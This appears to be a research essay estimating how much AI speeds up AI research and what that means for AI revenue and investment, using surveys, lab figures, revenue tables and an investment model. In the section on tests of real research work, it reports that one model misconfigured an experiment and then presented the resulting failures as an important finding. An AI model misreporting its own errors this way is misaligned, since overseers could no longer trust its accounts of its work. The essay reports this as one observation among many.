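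The gap between speed and value would make sense if people use AI for many extra low-value tasks. The value figures are the better guide to whether research is going faster.

Even these estimates may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those most interested in AI may have been most likely to answer.

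The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with believing the tools are very useful. But METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

### Figures from inside the labs

The highest estimate comes from a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 employees on its research teams, who were using a model called Claude Mythos Preview internally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic published the figure in the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. The question was about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the effect of low-value extra tasks. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and says many respondents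 may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

By the formula, a fourfold overall speedup also requires AI to help with most of the job. If AI made tasks ten times as fast, it would have to cover 83% of the work. This is conceivable for an engineer who mostly writes code, but harder to believe for a researcher who spends part of each day in meetings, reading results and waiting for experiments.

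Anthropic also tracks how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day into the company's codebase as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Daily lines per engineer had been flat for the four years before 2025, so the change is real and large. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal to it by mid-2026. Engineers may also merge code for minor projects that they would once have skipped.

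In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning running models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it could still be small. If it started at 0.01%, for example, it grew to only 1%. The growth suggests that OpenAI expects these models to be worth more than some of the experiments it could have run on the same chips, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

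### Tests on real research work

The surveys and polls date from spring 2026, and models have improved since then. Epoch AI has tested how well newer models do the work of its own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

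A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI reduces the time needed by 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. If nobody notices a mistake like this early, it can waste more time than the AI saved.

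The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow, each moving from partial help to near-full automation once the AI's work is good enough to use without checking everything.

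In a follow-up test in November 2026, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These tests measure what AI can do alone, so a researcher who works alongside the AI and corrects it early may gain much more than the scores suggest. Epoch AI's work also differs from building models, although much of it is research about AI.

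### The 15% threshold

The core loop reaches a strength of one only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Cunningham and colleagues derived their lower figure of 9% from the Anthropic poll.

Their calculation starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time. If research effort then rose fourfold over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the average gain was about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold increase.

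| Total gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the core loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.7% | 0.1 |
| 1.6x | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| 2x | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| 4x | 9% | 0.6 |
| 9.4x | 15% | 1 |

If AI slowed researchers down in early 2025 as much as it slowed the developers in METR's first trial, the average gain per ECI point rises only to about 10%, still short of 15%. A second weakness is that the fourfold estimate was for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. But the average would reach 15% only if the fourfold gain came from fewer than ten points.

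The ECI itself is a larger problem, because a point can reflect very different skills. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On a version of the index covering only software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. A point gained in mathematics may do less for AI research than a point gained in coding.

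Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per ECI point from spending. If a lab divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI for research reflects how much that AI contributes. The gain per point is then this share multiplied by how much one point improves the AI's work, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. No lab publishes the share, but it would be 6% if compute made up 60% of research spending and a tenth of that compute ran coding agents. The gain per point would then be only 1% to 2%. For a gain of 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI for research.

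This estimate could easily be too low. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from older models, and a lab that has just increased its use of agents 100-fold has probably not yet reached the share it wants. But the estimate is still another reason to doubt that the gain is as high as 9%.

### Whether compute limits the gain

The fourfold estimate covers only what people produce, but the other main input to research is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

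Sceptics argue that labs already keep all their chips busy, so engineers who set up experiments faster only make the queue longer. Ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, so the most informative experiments also need the most computing power. Choosing which to run takes good judgement, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI is still weak at this. Coding agents also use chips that could have run experiments. And if a shortage of engineers had been holding the labs back, they could have hired more.

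The labs' total staff has grown two- to threefold a year, which would make little sense if extra labour were nearly useless. Engineers can also save compute by finding bugs before a run starts or by making the code more efficient. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger against claims of very large gains than against the claim that AI makes research, say, 1.5 times as fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how readily labs replace one with the other when relative prices change. Extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but achieves almost nothing without more compute if it is close to zero.

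Data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give two contradictory estimates of the elasticity. It is 2.58 when compute is measured in operations, but about zero when compute is measured by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the scale of the largest models. The estimates differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

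The data cannot show which measure is right, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The range of their results still helps show how much the choice of measure matters. The table below applies that range to a lab where compute supplies 60% of research effort and people supply 40%, as in the earlier example, and the amount of compute stays fixed.

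| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed-up if people produce 2x as much | Research speed-up if people produce 4x as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even with the highest elasticity, Anthropic's fourfold gain for its staff makes research only twice as fast. That would lower the gain per ECI point from 9% to about 4%. With METR's range of 1.4x to 2x and an elasticity of 1, research is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. The evidence therefore seems to best support a research speed-up of 1.1x to 2x in spring 2026, with the lower half of that range more likely.

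Better data could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at the labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. But Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not end the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can accept that engineers write eight times as much code but still expect little extra progress.

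### Whether the gain is rising

The figure of 9% per ECI point is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, which could change their result. If the gain per point started at zero in February 2025 and rose steadily until the total reached fourfold, the latest point would have added about 17%, slightly more than the threshold. If the total was only twofold, the latest point would have added about 9%.

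Several measurements show AI becoming more useful for research. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. In a standard Anthropic test, a model rewrites the code for training a small AI model to make it run faster. Anthropic's best model made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

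AI may also be improving at judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest a next step for each. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

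The increase may also slow. METR's respondents forecast a gain of 2.5x for March 2027, a smaller proportional rise than the year before. The largest improvements are on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, and some of these have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can only become twice as efficient. They expect AI progress to come in spurts, as AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and further gains then depend on progress on the rest. Amdahl's law also applies here, so if AI could eliminate the cost of half the training process, training would become only twice as efficient.

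### How large a gain the investment argument needs

The investment argument can hold with a gain well below 15% per ECI point, because it relies on outside money to buy more compute. A core loop with a strength of 0.1 or 0.3 still makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would, which may be enough to attract some of that money.

If the research speed-up stays at 1.3 times, its effect is small. With a return to research of 1, algorithms eventually become 1.3 times as efficient as they would have been without AI help, and the gain then stops growing. This adds 1.7 ECI points. The index has recently risen by at least ten points a year, so the lab would be at most about two months ahead.

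A speed-up that keeps growing as models improve has a larger effect. If people and compute grow at the same rate as before, capability rises 1/(1 − L) times as fast in the long run, where L is the strength of the core loop. At a gain of 3% per point, L is about 0.2 and capability rises about a quarter faster, so four years of progress would take a little over three. If we take the fourfold estimate at face value, capability would rise about 2.4 times as fast, but this ignores compute limits.

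AI has been helping researchers since 2025, so the recent trend already includes some of this acceleration, as do investors' extrapolations from it. At ten ECI points a year, 25% faster progress adds 2.5 points a year. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the gain the evidence supports is equivalent to two or three such updates a year. The investment argument works only if customers will pay noticeably more for these updates or if investors see them as a sign of larger gains to come.

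## Whether faster research produces revenue that investors can see

A lab can make money from research automation both by selling customers the coding agents that its own researchers use and by using those agents to finish its next model sooner, then charging for that model. Outsiders can see tool sales directly in revenue, but they have to infer faster work inside the lab from better models, system cards, securities filings and public statements by staff.

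These signs are not equally reliable. A company chooses what to put in a system card, and Anthropic's fourfold estimate came from a poll of its own staff. False statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties, but filings mostly cover money. Anthropic's S-1, which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, also discusses research automation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. The filing also names recursive self-improvement as a safety risk, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). Investors can learn from these passages that Anthropic is betting on research automation, but not how much faster its research has become.

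### The revenue record

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), citing an updated filing, reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Readers can work out the quarters in between from the company's annual and half-year totals.

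| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | about $2.0 billion | roughly 45% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | roughly 130% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, back to about its late 2025 rate. At 47% a quarter, revenue would rise 4.7-fold in a year, well above the yearly tripling that Epoch AI describes as the industry's recent trend. But the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so a larger revenue base doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

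OpenAI is still privately held, so the public knows its revenue mainly from leaks. These usually give annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales a recent period's revenue to twelve months. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

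Run rates can be accurate. In late May 2026, Anthropic disclosed one of $47 billion, which SiliconANGLE (2026) converted to $11.75 billion a quarter, and actual second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion. Comparing companies is harder because they calculate run rates differently. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products, while Forlini reports that the company declined to explain its method. Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners such as cloud companies. In September, many outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that it was about $50 billion and that the larger figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. By Anthropic's method, the two companies were therefore about level in September. AI stocks fell on the Axios report (Wheatley, 2026, *AI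 stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

### Better models and sales

Both slowdowns followed disappointing models. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weaker third quarter to its models performing worse in practice than its rivals' models. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model and claims that customers use less AI in summer. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after GPT-6.2 came out to poor reviews, and insiders told the Journal that customers had not increased their spending.

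Sales can react this fast because customers mostly pay for what they use. About 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from usage charges, and its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, is about 900%. A customer whose agent can now finish longer jobs will run it more and pay more the same month, without signing a new contract, but can also cut spending just as quickly.

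This supports part of the second premise, since a better model seems to bring in money within months. But in both cases, the result depended on how a company's models compared with its rivals', and customers can switch between companies without increasing the industry's total revenue. A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee sales either. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7, but users didn't like either model.

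It is harder to tell how much of the revenue comes from research automation. Suppose AI help adds 2.5 ECI points a year to the usual ten, as a gain of 3% per point would. Suppose also that the industry's revenue triples each year and that better models account for half of this growth, meaning that they alone would raise revenue 1.7-fold. Each ECI point then raises revenue by about 5.6%, and the extra 2.5 points raise it by about 15%. Revenue would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of threefold.

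That is worth a lot of money, but investors would need years of data to detect it from revenue alone. It raises quarterly growth from 32% to about 36%, a small change next to the fall of almost 100 percentage points in Anthropic's quarterly growth between spring and summer 2026. A much larger research gain would be easier to notice. If progress were 2.4 times as fast, as the fourfold staff estimate implies when compute limits are ignored, revenue would grow more than sixfold a year under the same assumptions. Anthropic has grown even faster than that. But OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, and its revenue has stalled, so Anthropic's growth must also have some other explanation.

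### How much of the money comes from coding

The most detailed estimates come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which combines a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies with the firm's analysis of the market. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so its estimates of which AI companies are ahead deserve some caution. The firm estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on using AI, based on spending rates in September 2026. The figure for 2025 was $33 billion, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

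Applications, meaning finished products rather than raw access to models, make up $77.3 billion of this. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives the amounts and growth rates for the two largest categories, and the rest of the table follows from these figures.

| Enterprise AI applications | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion | 7.7x |
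| Chatbots | $8.3 billion | $25.0 billion | 3.0x |
| Everything else | $6.3 billion | $18.3 billion | 2.9x |
| Total | $19.0 billion | $77.3 billion | 4.1x |

Coding accounts for 44% of the market and about half of its growth in the past year. Two products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take in $24 billion of the $34 billion in coding revenue, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Their $24 billion is about a fifth of the two companies' combined revenue, assuming $50 billion for OpenAI and annualising Anthropic's third quarter.

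An earlier figure for Anthropic alone gives a similar share. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The company's total was then $14 billion, according to the website The State of AI, so Claude Code made up 18% of it. Coding's true share is higher, because many programmers reach the labs' models through other companies' products or connect to them directly. Independent coding companies take in another $10.1 billion, and they often pay the labs for the models behind their products.

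Coding tools are the clearest case of research tools that customers also buy. Labs earn this revenue whether or not the tools have made AI research faster. But it gives them a commercial reason to improve the skill they most need for automating research, so they don't have to choose between that and earning revenue.

Part of this money comes out of existing software budgets. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This revenue is as good as any other for AI companies, but its source suggests a limit, because coding tools can't keep growing almost eightfold a year once they have absorbed most of what companies would otherwise spend on software and programmers. There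 is still room to grow, as only about two in ten respondents said their organisations were using coding agents at scale.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Most skills that help improve AI are harder to sell than coding. Narrow capabilities are skills that help improve algorithms, such as making training code run faster on a particular chip or setting up an experiment and reading its results. Broad capabilities let AI do ordinary jobs across the economy from start to finish. These jobs may involve using a company's accounting software, remembering what a client asked for a month ago, or handling physical objects.

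Narrow capabilities can improve much faster because a computer can often score the result. A lab can find out within hours whether rewritten training code does the same work in less time, reward the model for every success, and repeat this thousands of times. Anthropic's models have improved very quickly on one such task. By contrast, an insurance claim may take months to settle, and even then people may disagree about whether the insurer handled it well. Labs also have their own experts and years of records of AI research, while the records of insurance work belong to insurers.

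Some narrow progress carries over to other kinds of work. If a lab learns to train any model with half the compute, it can use the savings to make a better model for every kind of customer. If it only learns to train more efficiently on problems with automatic tests, programmers will benefit but bookkeepers may not. Much depends on whether AI can help create training material for other jobs. The employee who used internal tools to generate training environments did a version of this. If AI can build a convincing simulation of an accounts department as easily as one of a software project, research automation will widen the range of work AI companies can sell.

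Without this kind of transfer, research could accelerate for a long time before revenue did. The lab's models would score higher on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and its staff would report ever larger gains, while most companies would find little new to buy. Menlo Ventures' figures are some evidence of this. Spending on everything except coding roughly tripled in a year, which is fast but much slower than the 7.7-fold growth in coding.

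### Research or broad automation as the source of value

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary jobs will always be worth more than automating research. Much of the case rests on US economic history. Private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and public research probably added about as much, while labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year. About half of that growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more or better equipment). Spending follows a similar pattern, as the US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research.

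In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI estimates is around five times the effect of 1% more research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A company whose AI system could do both research and ordinary work would therefore find far more customers for ordinary work. It would also keep more of the benefit from ordinary work, because other firms can copy research results without paying for them.

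Epoch AI also doubts that AI could automate research long before other jobs. It judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other tasks need skills such as handling samples or coordinating with colleagues, and an AI system with all of these skills could already do most other jobs.

Critics have replied that AI research is unusual. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing some of their work pays off even if the AI is expensive to run. One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon's later successes cannot make up for a fatal mistake. Regulators place few limits on how labs do research, and AI companies know this work better than any other. The critics also object that Epoch AI mostly compares full automation with none, although people and AI can do research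 together. Coding agents were also much weaker when Epoch AI wrote that automating programming had brought only marginal benefits to research.

The two positions are compatible on revenue. AI could speed up AI research early, as the critics expect, and still earn most of its money from ordinary jobs, as Epoch AI expects. Research automation would then matter to investors mainly because it brings broad automation closer. The weakest point in Epoch AI's argument is its use of data on all US research, including drug trials and engineering, to draw conclusions about a small field that works almost entirely on computers. Its argument that most revenue will come from ordinary jobs is stronger. All business spending on AI is less than 0.4% of what the world's workers earn. If research gains never extend beyond coding and mathematics, AI companies will miss most of this market.

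The investment argument depends most on how soon broad automation follows narrow automation. If it follows within a year or so, research gains will soon turn into sales. If it takes five years, labs will have to fund themselves until then with coding revenue and money raised on the promise of later sales, and the expected slowdown in compute growth could come before those sales do.

### What customers gain

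Customers will keep raising their spending only if they believe it pays, and surveys give them little reason to believe so. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the share of companies that report any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Yotzov and others' survey of executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, also found little effect.

These answers and a fivefold rise in spending can both be right, partly because the spending is still small relative to the economy. At $177 billion, business spending on AI is less than 0.2% of world output. Companies could earn back twice what they spend and most executives would still not notice the effect on total profit, especially if a few large firms did most of the spending. AI use is concentrated in larger organisations. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in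 a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

But companies may also be spending without knowing what they get. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organisations with at least 100 employees, along with consultants who serve them. Only 10% of the organisations had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure, yet 63% planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year. Those with purchase plans were no more likely to have such a figure than those without. Of the organisations running AI in regular operation, 81% said the chips they used sat idle at least half the time.

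Spending that doesn't depend on measured returns can grow quickly while managers are optimistic, but it can also stop growing quickly when budgets tighten, because there is little evidence to defend it. Investors cannot tell from AI companies' revenue alone how much of it comes from customers who have checked that the tools pay for themselves. Usage charges offer some reassurance, because a company that finds an agent useless can stop running it, and Anthropic's existing customers have done the opposite.

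### Who keeps the gains

Competition can pass the benefit of better research to customers through lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. But pressure on prices may increase. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model is taking market share and that Amazon released its first open model, which anyone can download and run, in December 2026.

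Almost all the gains from open models have gone to users. The average price of open models fell by about two thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while closed models cost about $0.70. Open models' share of the tokens that US companies use rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Companies save money by doing a growing share of their AI work on open models, but those savings don't appear in any AI company's accounts and don't directly pay for new data centres.

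Lower prices reduce revenue only if use rises by less than prices fall. Assuming spending on models grew as fast as all business spending on AI, spending on open models rose about 3.6-fold while their price fell to a third, so companies used roughly eleven times as many tokens of these models. Some of that growth would have happened at the old price. AI agents have probably contributed a lot, since they can work overnight without anyone typing a prompt. They account for 80% of token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and their token use there has grown 37-fold since February 2026. With demand growing this fast, AI companies can cut prices and still earn more.

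Companies have also been willing to pay a premium for the best models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% the year before. Rojas says one reason customers stay is that engineering teams build their tests and review processes around one coding assistant and then find it costly to switch. But market share can also shift quickly. Google's share of what companies spend on direct access to language models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%.

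A lab can profit from research automation if its models improve faster than its rivals' models. When all labs improve at the same rate, the industry earns more only if better models expand the market. The market's growth from $33 billion to $177 billion suggests that they have so far, although wider adoption of existing models explains part of that growth.

Suppliers take a share of the gains as well. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under long contracts. Its expenses also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The owners of chips and data centres can still use the money they receive to build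 more compute, but less is left for Anthropic's investors.

Menlo Ventures' figures are more encouraging, but they are a poor measure of what investors earn. The firm estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on using AI, or $1.70 for every dollar of the $102.5 billion that companies spend on developing models. The $177 billion includes payments to companies that don't develop leading models, and the three largest labs receive only about $1.20 per dollar of development. The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the models for customers, and it compares this year's sales, mostly from earlier models, with spending on the next ones.

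### When the strongest models stay inside the lab

Research progress would no longer lead to sales if labs stopped releasing their best models. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

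A lab that kept its best model to itself could still use it for research and pass on some of the benefit to customers. For example, it could use the model to find better training methods, then apply them to a weaker model that it considers safe to sell. But the internal model would need chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, so heavy internal use might reduce sales in the short run.

The effect on revenue depends on whether the gap between internal and public models stays the same or widens. Under the earlier assumptions, models gain ten ECI points a year and each point adds 5.6% to revenue. If labs released every model six months later, public models would always be five points behind where they would otherwise have been, and revenue would be about a quarter lower. Once the delay was in place, revenue would grow as fast as before. If labs stopped releasing better models altogether,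 revenue would still grow about 1.7-fold a year at first, because companies would keep finding uses for existing models, but this growth would eventually run out.

A lab would find it hard to withhold its best model alone. OpenAI's revenue stalled within about two months of its rivals pulling ahead, and a lab that withheld its best model for a year would probably lose many more customers than OpenAI did. A joint decision or a legal requirement to withhold models would remove the threat from rivals, but the industry would earn less than it could.

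Investors might respond to a model even if its developer does not sell access to it. Reports that a model is too powerful to release can make the company look more valuable, but also riskier, since governments may restrict the model and the company may never earn revenue from it. Without sales figures, investors would have to rely on claims by companies that need their money, or on outside evaluators with access to the models.

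## How changed expectations alter planned investment

The third premise is that gains from research automation lead investors to expect higher returns from AI, and so to plan more spending. Those plans depend on the expected return on the next dollar invested, which can be far lower than the average return. A company uses its first chips for the most profitable work and each further batch for something less valuable. It should keep buying until it expects another batch to earn no more than it costs.

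Chips have to earn enough to cover the return investors require and the value the chips lose as they age. If investors require 15% a year and chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a dollar of chips has to earn 40 cents a year. A company should buy more chips if it expects the next dollar's worth to earn more than that, and stop if it expects less. News about AI can change either what a company expects chips to earn or how much they have to earn.

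### The desired stock of capital

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, build a model of AI investment on this rule. The AI sector uses capital, such as chips and data centres, to produce output, and its productivity occasionally jumps in a "boom". Companies choose next year's capital before they know whether a boom will come. If they can expand without delay or extra cost, they want this much:

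K* = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

where Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1 − α)ξ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K* | Desired capital stock | To be found |
| z | Current productivity of the AI sector | Rises 2.69-fold in a boom |
| α | Capital share, the percentage change in output from 1% more capital | 1/3 |
| r | Yearly return that investors require | 0.15 |
| δ | Share of its value that capital loses each year | 0.25 |
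| p | Perceived chance of a boom in the coming year | Varies |
| ξ | Size of a boom, as a natural logarithm | 0.99 |
| Ω | Factor by which a possible boom raises the expected earnings of capital | 1 if p is zero |

With a capital share of one third, doubling the number of chips raises output by only 26%, so each extra chip earns less than the one before. The amount of capital that companies want is proportional to productivity, because if productivity doubles, they can double their stock before earnings on the last dollar of capital fall back to 40 cents. A boom would raise the earnings of chips already in place by 93%, so a 50% chance of a boom raises their expected earnings by about 47%.

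Actual and forecast spending give an estimate of a boom's size. Before AI spending took off, the five largest hyperscalers had a capital stock of about $620 billion, by the Wachters' estimate. If a boom makes them want B times as much capital, and they then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, their total spending is $620 billion × (1.75B − 0.75). Setting this equal to the $2.45 trillion that the companies have spent or will probably spend from 2024 to 2027 gives B = 2.69.

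This calculation assumes that the spending will at least break even, so it shows what managers would have to believe for their plans to make sense. Those beliefs could be wrong. The Wachters point to the optical-fibre networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that never came. The calculation also cannot separate research automation from other reasons for optimism, such as the popularity of chatbots.

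### A possible boom and an actual one

The table applies the formula to the years after this first boom, when companies may expect another.

| Perceived chance of another boom within a year | Desired capital | Compared with a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,669 billion | −5% |
| 4% | $1,763 billion | |
| 15% | $2,032 billion | +15% |
| 25% | $2,287 billion | +30% |
| 50% | $2,966 billion | +68% |
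| 100% | $4,490 billion | +155% |

Raising the perceived chance of a boom from 25% to 50% increases desired capital by about 30%, and raising it from 4% to 50% increases it by 68%. An actual boom increases desired capital by 169% if the chance of a further boom stays the same. Promising signs therefore increase investment less than realised gains do. Even companies certain of a boom next year would only be making purchases early that they would otherwise make after it.

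Research automation has so far produced gains much smaller than a 2.7-fold boom, which changes the comparison. In the earlier revenue example, AI help added about 15% to what the industry would otherwise earn in a year. If higher productivity caused all of that, desired capital would also rise by about 15%. It would rise by the same amount if investors raised their estimate of the chance of a boom from 4% to 15%. A modest gain could therefore have twice the effect on investment if investors also took it as a sign of larger gains.

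A change in expectations produces a burst of spending rather than lasting growth. In the Wachters' main example, the perceived chance of a boom jumps from about zero to 50% in 2028. Companies then spend $1,715 billion that year, compared with the $417 billion they would need to replace worn-out equipment. If no boom follows, spending falls to $741 billion in 2029, even though managers are just as optimistic. When the perceived chance drops to 4%, companies already own more chips than they want, so they would buy none for a year. Real companies adjust more slowly, and the Wachters assume elsewhere that they close a third of the gap between the chips they own and the chips they want each year. Even so, expectations can sustain growth in compute only if they keep rising or if real gains confirm them.

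The model also limits how long investors can stay so optimistic. If they expected the annual chance of a boom to stay above 9% indefinitely, the AI sector's expected growth would exceed the 15% return they require, and the sector would be worth an infinite amount. The Wachters therefore allow the 50% chance for only two years. Their long-run figure of 4% comes from share prices, which they think imply dividend growth of about 7% a year. They attribute all of this growth to AI booms, so the 4% is rough and perhaps too high.

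Optimism about AI can also raise the cost of capital. Booms make the future less certain, and people who expect to be richer save less. Wachter and Wachter estimate that if AI came to dominate the economy, the extra return investors demand for holding shares would rise by about three percentage points and the safe interest rate by half a point. Adding both to the required return would reduce desired capital by about 12%. The effect is close to zero while AI remains a small part of the economy.

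### Investing in stages

The formula assumes that companies act on their average expectation and buy everything at once. When returns are very uncertain, a company can often do better by building part of a project first. Epoch AI expects AI investors to do this, and notes that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

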